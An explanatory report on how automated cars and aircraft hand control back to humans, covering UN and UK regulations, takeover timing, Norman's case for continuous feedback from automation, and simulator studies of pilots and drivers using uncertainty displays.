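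During a request, the driver can also take over by holding the wheel while the car confirms that the driver is attentive. The car has to detect that the driver's eyes are mainly on the road ahead, that their eyes are on the mirrors, or that their head is turned mainly towards the driving task. Touching the wheel alone is not enough, which is sensible because drivers often touch it before they look up. If the driver presses a pedal without holding the wheel, the car issues a request and the automation keeps steering.

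If a collision is imminent, the car may delay releasing control until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or suppress a driver input that would cause a crash. After the release, it must not automatically switch to a lesser system that keeps steering or controlling speed, because this could leave the driver unsure who is doing what. It may, however, fade out some steering support, which leaves a small amount of shared control at the end of an otherwise complete transfer.

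None of these tests measures whether the driver understands the traffic. A driver can look straight ahead and still not know that a motorcycle is overtaking. A car could require more evidence, such as a mirror check before a lane change, but each extra condition delays the handover to drivers who are ready. Gaze and grip are probably a reasonable compromise for a dashboard sensor.

### The newer rules

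Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved broader rules for automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells security software to carmakers, explains that the rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from features that do not. When a feature needs one, the car must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

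The new rules set an overall goal, that the car be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and leave the engineering to manufacturers, who must support their claims with simulation, track tests, road tests and audits. This suits handbacks quite well, because the right waiting time varies with speed, traffic and the driver. But outsiders will find it harder to predict what a given car will do than under a rule that specifies 4 and 10 seconds.

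It was unsettled whether a car with a person ready to take over should meet a higher standard for where it stops than a car without one. The engineering body SAE argued in a proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), that both must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules. That seems right, because if the person misses a request to take over, nobody is driving either car.

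The forum adopted identical requirements under two treaties, and neither version automatically binds every country:

- **Regulation 185**, under a 1958 agreement, lets a car approved in one member country be sold in the others. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it becomes law six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. In December 2026 it is therefore not yet in force. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects it to take effect in January 2027.
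- **The global technical regulation**, under a 1998 agreement, also covers the United States, China and Canada. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains, each country then has to start its own process for bringing some or all of it into national law. NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.

Regulation 157 remains relevant to systems approved under it. An amendment proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt only systems already approved under the new regulation.

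Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties the handover to criminal liability. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", is generally not liable for how an authorised car drives itself. That protection lasts until the person takes control or the time allowed after a transition demand runs out. The person must be able to perceive the demand and have long enough to respond, and the car must deal safely with a failure to do so. The deadline therefore determines when the car falls back, and a court can use it to decide who was responsible. The act became law in May 2024, but most of the system depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

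### The cars themselves

Few drivers have received a takeover request from a Level 3 car. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW added a system to its 7 Series there in 2024 for use in traffic at up to 60 km/h. Both had approval under Regulation 157, so neither could normally begin stopping the car until at least 10 seconds after a request.

Carmakers have since found it hard to justify the expense. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, the owner of Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved its Level 3 programme because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes-Benz would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class for similar reasons. The Chinese government approved two Level 3 models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for trials on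 designated roads in December 2025. The European withdrawals were reportedly commercial decisions, so they provide little evidence about whether drivers take over safely.

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so they have to rely on their own fallback and on remote staff. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, more than double the year before.

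### Autopilot and the last second before impact

Most cars with automated steering are only at Level 2. In June 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

This time budget was shorter than almost any human takeover time, and it would have been indefensible if those drivers had been entitled to look away. But Autopilot was a Level 2 system, and Tesla required its drivers to supervise it at all times, so they were supposed to respond to the road whether or not a signal came. Where NHTSA had video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact, which would normally be enough time to brake.

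A system may disengage at the last moment because it has only just recognised an unavoidable collision, so the timing does not support the conclusion some people drew from the finding, that Autopilot switched itself off so that Tesla could deny it was in use. A late release also does not keep a crash out of the official record, since NHTSA's reporting order covers systems that were on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

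A driver who has stopped supervising a system like Autopilot is as far out of the loop as someone reading in a Level 3 car, but gets no dependable takeover request and has no guaranteed fallback. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it concluded that the system's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets separate rules for cars with such systems, under which the driver stays responsible throughout.

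### Autopilots that disconnect first and warn afterwards

Aviation rules concentrate on how much the transfer disturbs the flight path. Under 14 CFR 25.1329, the US certification rule for airliner autopilots, disengagement in normal conditions may cause only a minor disturbance, well within the crew's abilities. In rare or abnormal conditions the disturbance may be larger, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, strength or alertness. The rule requires a visible and audible warning to each pilot after the autopilot disengages, but sets no minimum warning time beforehand.

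This approach directly addresses the hidden corrections on China Airlines Flight 006 and Comair Flight 3272. The FAA's advisory circular on the rule, AC 25.1329-1C, goes further under the heading "bark before bite". It describes autopilots that operated near the limit of their authority for a long time without the crew noticing. It recommends an alert when a disconnection could leave the pilots with an aircraft that is unusually hard to control, and gives a sustained roll correction as one example. It also advises designers to set thresholds that avoid nuisance alerts. The advice is not binding, since manufacturers can show compliance in other ways.

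In 2013, Geiselman and colleagues proposed adding the protocol's missing steps, so that the autopilot would warn the pilots before disconnecting and wait for them to acknowledge. The benefit is clearest when the autopilot can still fly. Suppose the invented autopilot is correcting for a fault that takes up another 2% of its control authority each second. It warns the pilot at 60%, and the pilot acknowledges 8 seconds later. The pilot has had time to look at the instruments and grip the wheel. But the correction has grown to 76%, so the pilot must supply more input than at the moment of the warning, whereas the driver's task does not get harder while a car waits on a clear road.

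The autopilot also needs a rule for when the pilot doesn't respond. It cannot park, so it has to keep flying until it reaches its limit, and then the pilot gets the abrupt transfer the protocol was meant to prevent. Waiting is even harder when the autopilot has lost its data, as on Air France Flight 447. It might hold a fixed pitch and thrust for a few seconds, which would have given that crew a calmer start. Requiring only an acknowledgement would probably have helped them less, since the pilot flying announced almost immediately that he had the controls.

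## The argument for continuous information and how it can be given

A pilot who acknowledges a warning has noticed the handback, but may still not know what led up to it. Norman argued that automation should provide that background earlier, while it is still flying the aircraft. The argument, published by the Royal Society in 1990, has five steps:

1. Automation cannot handle every abnormal situation, so a person must be ready to take over.
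2. That person needs an up-to-date picture of the system. Someone who is not doing the task can get it only from displays or from other people.
3. Automation corrects a growing problem without drawing attention to it, so the picture becomes outdated just when it starts to matter.
4. The same thing happens without automation when the person at the controls says nothing. The cause is therefore missing feedback and not automation as such.
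5. Designers should make automation give continual feedback, as a good colleague would.

Norman supports the fourth step with the example of a 1979 crash on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. As a commuter aircraft came in to land, the first officer said it was too low, and the captain didn't answer. This was normal, because the captain hardly ever answered and often flew low. He was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. This time, however, the captain was incapacitated and may already have died of a heart attack. The aircraft crashed, seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

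A silent person at the controls can be as hard to understand as an autopilot. But these cases also show that human crew members don't reliably keep each other informed, although the next part of the argument relies on a crew that does.

### Two ways to hand over an aircraft

Norman imagines two captains, one who hands the aircraft to the autopilot and one who hands it to a first officer to fly by hand. Both have, in effect, automated the flying. If a fault develops slowly, the autopilot compensates, and the crew will notice only by chance. The first officer would probably mention having to make ever larger corrections and wonder aloud why.

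That remark is useful even though it contains no diagnosis. The captain learns about a trend that the main instruments don't show, while the first officer can still keep the wings level. In the fuel leak case, the second officer's puzzled remark about a gauge was enough to make the captain look around.

A thought experiment shows what we expect to happen, and Norman planned a formal study to check it. Besides being able to talk with the captain, the first officer can feel the change. Someone who has to push harder and harder on a control will almost certainly notice, but an autopilot needs additional software to compare its present effort with its effort ten minutes ago.

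Designers have had little reason to add that software, because the autopilot flies just as well without it. The US certification rule, as given in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires a display of the autopilot's current mode and any change of mode. The mode shows pilots what the autopilot is set to do, such as hold an altitude, but not how much effort that takes.

### Asking before taking over

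Woods and Sarter based a design target on the comparison with a colleague. Pilots should be able to tell when the automation is having trouble, when its correction is extreme or becoming so, and when it is competing for control of the same surface. They propose feedback that increases gradually or in stages, instead of one alarm for each condition.

Dekker and Woods applied the idea to air traffic control. Software that keeps aircraft apart would continuously report how difficult this was becoming, and why. The controller could ask about the difficulty and investigate it before deciding whether to intervene.

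Suppose the software has twelve safe ways to route a group of aircraft, and ten minutes later only three are left. A conflict alarm would stay silent because no two aircraft are too close. A controller who sees the number falling can ask why and learn that a thunderstorm has closed the southern routes.

Seeing the problem is of limited use if the controller can only respond by taking over completely. Woods and Sarter therefore want people to be able to correct the automation while it continues to work, either in detail or in general terms. For example, the controller might tell the software to keep all aircraft north of the storm and let it choose the routes.

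Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, describe a design of this kind for an aircraft with damaged controls. The autopilot flies throughout, and the pilot watches how much control authority is left. If authority runs low, the pilot gives the autopilot two numbers. One is an estimate of how well the damaged controls still work. The other determines how far the autopilot may fall short of its commands to keep some authority in reserve.

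### Gathering evidence while the machine still copes

Continuous information could ease the dilemma of whether to intervene early or late. In the invented example, the disturbance grows by 1% of the autopilot's control authority each second, so the autopilot reaches its limit after 100 seconds. Suppose the pilot needs 15 seconds to work out what is wrong and 8 seconds to take over. An alarm at 80% leaves 20 seconds, which is 3 too few. A pilot who notices the autopilot's growing effort at 40 seconds understands the problem at 55 and has 45 seconds left, which is enough time to try to correct the cause, take over or watch a little longer.

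An alarm at 40% would give the same notice, but with the gusts from the threshold calculation, about one gust in 14 would set it off, or roughly four an hour. A gauge that rises past 40% in a gust does not interrupt anyone, and a pilot who is looking at it will see it fall again.

Dekker and Woods describe a double bind in which evidence builds up only as time runs out. A continuous report lets the person use the waiting time, though it doesn't slow the problem down. The pilot investigates while the autopilot holds the aircraft steady, rather than starting when the alarm sounds, then chooses when to take over and knows how much correction to expect.

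The pilot still has to decide whether to take over. At 55 seconds the disturbance might be about to level off, and taking over means supplying 55% of full control input by hand. In effect, the pilot now sets the threshold instead of the machine. This helps if the pilot has information that the machine lacks, such as that the aircraft is about to leave an area of turbulence, but it doesn't help with facts that nobody has, such as the destination of the aircraft without a radio.

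The pilot also has to look at the gauge. Suppose the trend is recognisable from 30 seconds onwards. The pilot must look by 77 seconds to have the necessary 23 seconds left. A pilot who checks the gauge once a minute has a 78% chance of looking in that 47-second interval (47 ÷ 60). In the other 22% of cases the pilot will need an alarm, so it would be a mistake to remove the alarm when adding the gauge.

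### What the machine can report

A report can describe the same disturbance in several ways. In this table, the autopilot estimates growth from the last 20 seconds of readings. With the measurement error assumed earlier, the estimate is accurate to about 0.2 percentage points per second.

| Report | At 20 s | At 50 s | At 80 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank angle, as pilots see it now | 0° | 0° | 0° |
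| Effort | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Trend | +1 point per second | +1 point per second | +1 point per second |
| Predicted time to the limit | 80 s | 50 s | 20 s |
| The same prediction with its uncertainty | 67–100 s | 42–63 s | 17–25 s |
| Reason | Countering a roll to the right | Countering a roll to the right; engines normal | Countering a roll to the right; left fuel tank draining |

Effort is the simplest to calculate. Eraslan and colleagues use its complement, which they call capacity for manoeuvre:

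capacity for manoeuvre = 1 − (current control input ÷ maximum control input)

The fraction of control remaining is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at the three moments. When there are several controls, the measure is the smallest fraction, since one control can run out while the others are hardly in use. But effort alone is a weak early sign. About a quarter of the gusts in the threshold calculation take more than 20% of the available control to counter, so the reading at 20 seconds looks ordinary. A reading above 80% is a stronger sign, since only one gust in 200 takes that much, but by then the pilot has little time.

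The trend is more informative at 20 seconds, because few gusts keep growing for that long. But the trend is the same at 80 seconds, so it doesn't show the pilot how urgent the problem has become. The predicted time to the limit shows this in seconds, the unit that matters for a takeover. This prediction is least certain at the beginning, when the pilot has the most time to use it.

An automated system can also report its confidence in what it perceives, such as lane markings. This matters for driving because a car can reach many of its operating limits without any increase in effort. A car steers no harder as it approaches roadworks, so an effort gauge would stay low right up to the cones. The driver would learn more from seeing the distance to the limit or a drop in confidence in what the cameras detect.

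Reasons help an operator choose what to do, since a fuel leak and an engine failure need different responses. But reasons take longer to read than a gauge, and they can mislead. A pilot who accepts "fuel tank draining" when the cause is ice will work on the wrong problem.

### Moving controls, displays, sound and speech

In many aircraft, the autopilot already gives pilots continuous information by moving their own control wheel. Norman therefore accepts that the crews did not lack information in the technical sense. Woods and Sarter distinguish data that is merely available from data that is observable, meaning that people can understand it without much mental work. On China Airlines Flight 006, the wheel was visibly turned 20 degrees, but a pilot had to know that the autopilot's limit was about 23 degrees to see how serious this was. A mark at the limit would have made that easier. On some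 airliners, including the Airbus A330, the pilots' sidesticks don't move with the autopilot.

A peripheral display is one that people can read without looking straight at it, such as a strip of light above the instruments that lengthens as the automation works harder. Woods and Sarter want displays to emphasise changes, show what should happen next, and form a pattern that pilots can check at a glance. They consider the moving map, which shows the aircraft's position and planned route, an excellent example. The small text labels that show the autopilot's mode are much worse at this. A pilot told them that changes can always go unnoticed "unless you stare at it".

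Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere. Norman's keynote *The Human Side of Automation* (2014) gives the example of parking sensors, which beep faster as the car gets closer to an obstacle. Drivers understand the beeps at once, but they only have to listen for the minute it takes to park. Woods and Sarter doubt that pilots would want a sound whenever the autopilot adjusts the trim, and suggest signalling only extreme action or real trouble. That would be more bearable, but a sound that starts only when the autopilot is working hard again needs a threshold.

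Speech can carry reasons as well as amounts, but it is slow. A ten-word remark takes about four seconds, and it competes with the radio and the crew's own conversation. Woods and Sarter list voice alerts that talk too much in the wrong situations among the known mistakes in designing feedback. They recommend testing prototypes with crews, alongside all the other signals that might occur at the same time, to adjust how noticeable a signal is, when it comes and how much information it gives.

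### Sharing the controls or taking turns

The remaining channel is touch. In haptic shared control, the automation applies force to the steering wheel or pedal while the driver holds it. The steering wheel still determines the angle of the car's wheels, so the driver can go along with the force or push against it. The alternative is traded control, in which the automation drives until the driver takes over. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) set out a debate they had held in their lectures over ten years.

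Abbink argues that the driver and the automation should share control of the steering. Drivers who always have their hands on the wheel can feel what the automation is about to do, learn where it performs badly, and react quickly when it fails. They can also correct it without switching it off. If a driver steers a little further from a parked lorry, the car can register the correction and adjust its path next time. Nobody has to choose an alarm threshold, because drivers can always feel the automation's force on the wheel. Abbink would share control only as long as the driver is responsible for the car. Once a manufacturer can take responsibility, Abbink also prefers that the driver and the automation take turns.

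De Winter replies that sharing control preserves human errors that automation could eliminate. Automatic emergency braking, for example, saves lives by acting without the driver. Sharing also improves ordinary driving only modestly, and mostly in tasks that automation does better alone, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. The force can also confuse the driver. If the car starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in lane, they push against each other. If the driver follows the car's intended path, the force may be too weak to feel, and the driver may not know whether the system is on.

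De Winter and Dodou objected to continuous guidance itself in an earlier paper, *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*. They cite research on motor learning in which people came to depend on guidance and performed worse without it. People who have adapted to a steady force may also push the wrong way when it suddenly disappears. De Winter and Dodou would therefore give feedback only when the driver strays outside an acceptable range, which is a threshold signal. Their objection applies more strongly to forces that help the driver steer than to a gauge of the autopilot's effort, because drivers don't use the gauge to steer.

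Petermeijer proposes that the better arrangement depends on how complex the surroundings are. Taking turns suits motorways, where the car can give a long warning and can stop safely if nobody responds. Sharing suits moderately complex roads, where the limits are unclear and the time budget is unknown in advance. In the most complex surroundings, such as busy city centres, people should drive themselves. This hypothesis is sensible, and it shows that Abbink and De Winter mostly have different situations in mind. Petermeijer also notes that there is little evidence that physical contact keeps the driver mentally engaged. A driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else.

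Shared control has two limitations for handbacks that the debate mostly leaves aside. First, a driver who must hold the wheel cannot read a book, so shared control is an alternative to a Level 3 car and doesn't make its handback any easier. Second, the force on the wheel reflects what the car is doing now, not how close it is to its limit, so a driver on a straight road towards a closed lane would feel almost nothing.

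### Irritation, inattention and unrecognised trouble

Constant reports can be annoying. Norman compared the attempts of the time to a nagging "back-seat driver", and the 2014 keynote calls too many signals worse than too few. People may also stop noticing a constant signal after a while. This is not always a problem, because drivers who ignore the sound of their engine still notice when it suddenly changes. But a sound that follows a slowly growing disturbance also changes slowly, so the gradual growth that makes masking dangerous also makes the signal easy to miss. Raising the signal in distinct steps, as Woods and Sarter suggest, should help.

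The problem gets worse as the number of machines grows. If each of 20 machines gives five seconds of spoken updates a minute, the supervisor has to listen to 100 seconds of speech every minute. The controllers in the study by Dekker and Woods rejected announcements from every crew for this reason. A supervisor of many machines needs a visual summary that shows which few have problems. Guidance collected by the US Department of Transportation (2013) similarly recommends that cockpit displays show expanded information about the aircraft's systems only when the crew selects it or the phase of flight calls for it.

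The driver of a Level 3 car is entitled to ignore the road and will probably ignore a confidence gauge as well, so the car still needs a loud takeover request, a deadline and a fallback. Continuous information could help in the seconds after the request if the display showed the driver what had been happening, for example that the car had been losing track of the lane markings for the past minute.

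The most serious objection is that a machine can report only the difficulty it can detect. On Comair Flight 3272, for example, a gauge of the autopilot's effort would not have shown that ice had brought the wings closer to a stall. Similarly, a car whose cameras miss a stationary lorry has no basis for reporting low confidence about it. A reassuring reading may then be worse than none, because the person will feel safe looking away.

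### Making automation less capable or more capable

Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide this feedback in general. Any competent programmer could write software to monitor how far the autopilot had turned the control wheel, but the next fault might involve a different system. Software would need a model of the fuel system, including what each switch setting implied, to detect that tank 3 was losing fuel while the engines were drawing from tank 2. It would then have to report the problem as naturally as a colleague would. In 1989 such reasoning existed only in laboratories. Language models can now explain such a discrepancy in plain words, but designers still have to work out when a busy crew would want to hear about it.

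Norman blamed the problems on automation with intermediate intelligence, which could replace people in normal conditions but could neither handle every abnormality nor keep people informed. He proposed making it either less or more capable.

Less capable automation leaves more of the work to people, who then feel problems for themselves. The NTSB's recommendation that turboprop pilots fly by hand in icing conditions has this effect, but it also increases their workload. Norman accepted that automation had probably helped make flying safer.

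More capable automation would handle more faults itself or describe them better, and if it could handle everything, nobody would need feedback. Short of that, greater capability can make handbacks harder. *The Human Side of Automation* warns that people's attention wanders more as automation becomes more reliable, and that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete. An autopilot that handles twice as many faults but reports none of them could therefore leave its pilots less prepared for the faults it can't handle.

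The keynote proposes keeping the person involved by having them make decisions instead of monitoring the system. A driver would choose where to turn and how fast to travel, while the car worked out the exact steering and braking. This would give drivers a reason to follow the journey, but a driver who chooses a turn every few minutes can still be unaware that the car is having trouble detecting the lane.

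## What experiments show about continuous information

Norman's comparison of an autopilot with a first officer was a thought experiment. In 2025, researchers tested part of the idea in a simulator, with pilots who could feel the autopilot moving the controls but had no colleague to talk to.

### Pilots and moving controls

In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025), Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots two slowly growing problems in a simulated Piper Seneca, a small twin-engined propeller aircraft. Each pilot faced each problem once while flying by hand and once on autopilot, which moved the control column as it made corrections. The pilots thought they were judging how realistic the simulator was, and called out anything unusual.

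In the first problem, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds, and the reading on its pressure gauge began to fall at once. In the second, ice weakened the elevator, the tail surface that controls pitch, so the nose tended to rise. No instrument showed this. When the autopilot was on, it slowly moved the control column forward to hold the nose down, and the column reached the end of its travel after 92 seconds. The aircraft then stalled unless the pilot acted.

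| Problem | Flown | Average time to notice | Most common first cue | Noticed only as the stall began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | By hand | 20.8 s | The aircraft's motion (13 of 20) | None |
| Engine failure | On autopilot | 20.4 s | The pressure gauge (13 of 20) | None |
| Icing | By hand | 69.8 s | The nose kept rising (20 of 20) | 2 of 20 |
| Icing | On autopilot | 77.7 s | The column's movement (12 of 20) | 8 of 20 |

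Flying by hand gave no advantage with the engine failure, probably because pilots using the autopilot had more time to look at the gauges. It gave an advantage of about 8 seconds with the icing, but this difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

Holding the column made a bigger difference. Thirteen pilots kept their hands on it while the autopilot flew through the icing, and they noticed the problem about 23 seconds sooner than the other seven. Judging by the averages, they noticed after about 70 seconds, the same as when flying by hand. The others noticed after about 93 seconds, when the column could go no further. Six of the seven who weren't holding it noticed only as the aircraft began to stall, compared with two of the 13 who were. However, the pilots decided for themselves whether to hold the column, and more watchful pilots may be more likely to do so.

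This supports the NTSB's view that the Comair pilots would probably have felt the growing force on the wheel if they had been flying by hand. But the two pilots who flew by hand and noticed only at the stall seem to have been correcting the problem without realising it, which can mask a problem much as an autopilot does.

Pilots who noticed the problem did not necessarily know what it was. Many suspected a trim fault, a jammed elevator or shifted cargo, and only six named icing as the plausible cause. The movement of the control column shows the direction and size of a correction but not the reason for it.

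A moving control column seems to be a weak cue when pilots can see it but aren't holding it. In this experiment, the column moved in front of seven pilots for a minute and a half, and six missed it. Norman's informal repeat of the fuel leak incident suggested the same, but from a single run.

The unfamiliar cockpit probably made the problems harder for these pilots to notice, but they were also probably more alert than on a routine flight. An airliner would also have alerted them to problems like these. Earlier research doesn't always favour hands-on flying. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues cite simulator studies from 1977 and 1981 in which people monitoring an autopilot noticed deviations in heading and pitch sooner than people who were flying, perhaps because those flying were too busy. Where the evidence appears seems to matter more than who is flying, since pilots holding the controls notice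 a change in force and pilots with time to spare notice a change on a gauge.

A display can also show how reliable the automation is, which the controls cannot. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019) reports that McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 work in aviation found that operators who received continuous feedback about the automation's performance trusted it more appropriately than those who did not. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is performing well and doubting it when it is not. Most later experiments on this idea used cars.

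### Showing drivers how uncertain the car is

The simplest display is a symbol that appears when the car's automation is uncertain. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested such a symbol, a face with a doubtful expression, in a simulator. It compared drivers who saw the symbol with drivers who did not, while both groups did other tasks. According to Hopkins, the face appeared 3 seconds before an unclear situation, and only some of these situations required the driver to act.

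The symbol increased the minimum time to collision by 1.1 seconds on average. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle at its current speed, so a larger minimum means a wider safety margin. Drivers with the symbol also seemed more aware of the situation and better understood that the automation could fail. They trusted the automation more, even though the symbol was a repeated reminder of its limits. But the symbol was a face that stayed hidden until the car became uncertain, which makes it a threshold signal. The experiment is therefore evidence for an early, mild warning rather than for continuous information.

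Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, tested a display that was always on. Their 34 participants spent 20 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway, doing a visual search task on a tablet while fog thickened and cleared. One group also saw a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel. Its rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second at each increase. At the end, in thick fog, everyone received a takeover request 7 seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle.

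| | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first control input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

The first two differences were significant, but the third could be due to chance. So the display did not clearly make drivers respond faster, but they responded better, as one would expect if they already knew something about the traffic. When the researchers paused the drive at an earlier point and asked about the surroundings, the group with the heartbeat also gave more correct answers.

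Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen, but only the drivers with the heartbeat display trusted the car less and did less of the search task as the fog thickened. The display added little to what they could see outside, but it gave them a reason to look up. It also gave them plenty of notice, since the heart rate reached its maximum 40 seconds before the request came. No group received a plain warning 40 seconds ahead, so the experiment can't show whether that would have worked as well.

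### Continuous displays compared with alerts

*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) directly compared continuous information with warnings. In a simulator, 48 people drove with adaptive cruise control, so they still had to steer. Some received separate warnings, and others received a continuous indication of how close the system was to its limits. The drivers with continuous information relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better, and more often acted before a failure became serious. In a second experiment, a display that combined sight and sound did better than one that used either alone.

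Hopkins compared a takeover request with a reliability display at the University of Toronto. The 36 drivers, all aged 25 to 30, used a simulated Level 2 car that steered and kept its distance, and could earn money from a word-matching task on a tablet. Each driver made two trips without any display and two with one of the displays:

- **Takeover request.** A picture of hands on a steering wheel appeared 6 seconds before the failure, with a loud beep.
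- **Reliability display.** A stack of seven bars was always visible. It fell to five bars 26 seconds before the failure, then to four and three. At 6 seconds it fell to two bars and turned orange, with the same beep.

Some failures were predictable. At a junction, the car followed the line at the edge of the road into a turning lane. Drivers had learned in training that junctions could cause this, and could see the junction coming. In the unpredictable failures, the car suddenly veered right on a straight road.

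| Failure and display | Hands on the wheel before the failure | Took over before the failure | Average takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, takeover request | 95% | 37% | 0.7 s before |
| Predictable, reliability display | 100% | 94% | 3.0 s before |
| Unpredictable, takeover request | 100% | 41% | 0.6 s before |
| Unpredictable, reliability display | 94% | 82% | 2.7 s before |

Without any display, at most 18% of drivers in any group took over before the failure. The request-only display and the reliability display both got nearly everyone to hold the wheel in time. But most drivers with the request-only display waited for the failure, while most of those with the reliability display switched the automation off first. At the predictable failures, drivers with the reliability display also steered more steadily afterwards.

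The displays differed less on other measures. When the car veered off a straight road, each display reduced the time spent outside the lane by about 1.6 seconds. Drivers' tablet use during the last half minute did not differ significantly between the displays.

Hopkins acknowledges that the comparison was unfair to the takeover request. A failure followed every drop in the bars, so the reliability display also gave a longer warning that was never wrong. The first drop came 20 seconds before the beep. Lead-time studies suggest that a plain request 26 seconds before the failure might have worked as well. The beep still mattered, because even drivers with the reliability display took control about 3 seconds after it on average.

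*Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, by Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019), made the display less dependable. At the University of Iowa, 60 drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet during a 40-minute simulated drive, with a bonus for good scores. Six times, the car lost track of the lane markings, drifted towards the shoulder and issued a takeover request. There were three groups:

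- **Discrete.** Drivers saw a green symbol until the car requested a takeover.
- **Continuous visual.** Drivers also saw a confidence bar, which fell and turned yellow 5 seconds before the request.
- **Continuous audiovisual.** Drivers saw the same bar and heard a chime when it fell.

In the two continuous groups, the bar also fell four times without a failure and recovered after 5 seconds, so 4 of the 10 falls were false alarms.

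After a request, both continuous groups looked up sooner than the discrete group, and the audiovisual group took over faster than the other two. The visual display alone did not significantly shorten takeover time. The groups did not differ significantly in how soon drivers turned the wheel, but if anything, the discrete group steered sooner. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have grabbed the wheel by instinct because they were less prepared.

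The only difference between the audiovisual and visual groups was the chime, so the chime must account for the audiovisual group's faster takeovers. But a chime that sounds when confidence falls below a set level is another threshold alarm. The result suggests that drivers busy with a tablet gain more from an early sound than from a bar they have to look at.

Drivers also seldom acted on the bar before the request came. Across all three groups, they took over early in 25 of the 360 failures (7%). This isn't directly comparable with the results in Toronto, where the beep 6 seconds before the failure was an instruction to take over. In Iowa the request came only once the car had almost left its lane, and the yellow bar was not an instruction to act. Since four in ten of the bar's falls were false, waiting may also have been sensible.

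Drivers in the discrete group reported more trust in the car and more comfort with it than drivers who had seen its confidence fall. Lower trust and comfort are a disadvantage for a carmaker that wants satisfied customers, but the lower trust may have been good for safety. The car failed eight times in 40 minutes, so these drivers had good reason to trust it less. The experiment did not measure whether their trust matched the car's reliability. In Toronto, by contrast, average trust rose with both displays, perhaps because neither ever gave a false warning.

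### Failures that the car does not detect

The other two of the eight failures in Iowa were silent. The car drifted onto the shoulder as before, but the confidence bar stayed full and no request came. If the driver did nothing, the car eventually jerked back into the lane.

Only one of the 60 drivers took over correctly and in time in both silent failures. In 63 of the 120 failures, drivers looked up only after the jerk. When asked afterwards how likely they would have been to take over without an alert, drivers on average answered near the middle of the scale, so many greatly overestimated themselves.

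Results were so poor across the whole sample that no display could have helped much. A confidence bar depends on the same sensors as the takeover request, so both fail when the car does not detect that it has lost the lane. The reported results don't show whether drivers with a reassuringly full bar did worse than the others.

The moving control column in the icing experiment did not have this weakness. The column moved as the autopilot pushed against the rising nose, so a pilot holding it could feel that effort even if the autopilot had not recognised the ice or estimated its own confidence. Reporting effort has this advantage over reporting confidence only when the automation is working against the failure. A car that drifts out of its lane because it has misread the markings is not trying to correct the drift, so there is no effort to report.

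### What the displays cost in attention

A visual display takes some of the attention it is meant to direct to the road. Before the takeover request, drivers with the heartbeat display spent about 12% of their time looking at it. Even in clear air, they solved fewer search tasks than the other group. They also reported that the drive took more effort, and particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking in a car that hardly ever fails, and cite earlier research in which drivers who had to monitor an uncertainty display for a long time missed changes.

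A more detailed display can distract drivers more from the road. Hopkins describes an experiment by Kraft and colleagues that compared a simple display of the car's status with one that had six indicators, including whether the car had detected the vehicle in front and the lane markings. Drivers preferred the detailed display, but they spent more time watching it than the road.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether drivers with an uncertainty display pay more or less attention to other tasks. Two of the results in the table come from studies that Hopkins reviews. Helldin and colleagues designed the original seven-bar display, and Stockert and colleagues projected a green, yellow or red confidence bar onto the windscreen.

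| Experiment | Effect on the takeover | Effect on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Helldin and colleagues, seven bars | Faster | Drivers did more of it |
| Stockert and colleagues, coloured bar | Braked 4 s sooner on average | Drivers did less of it |
| Kunze and colleagues, heartbeat | Safer, but not clearly faster | Drivers did less of it, especially in fog |

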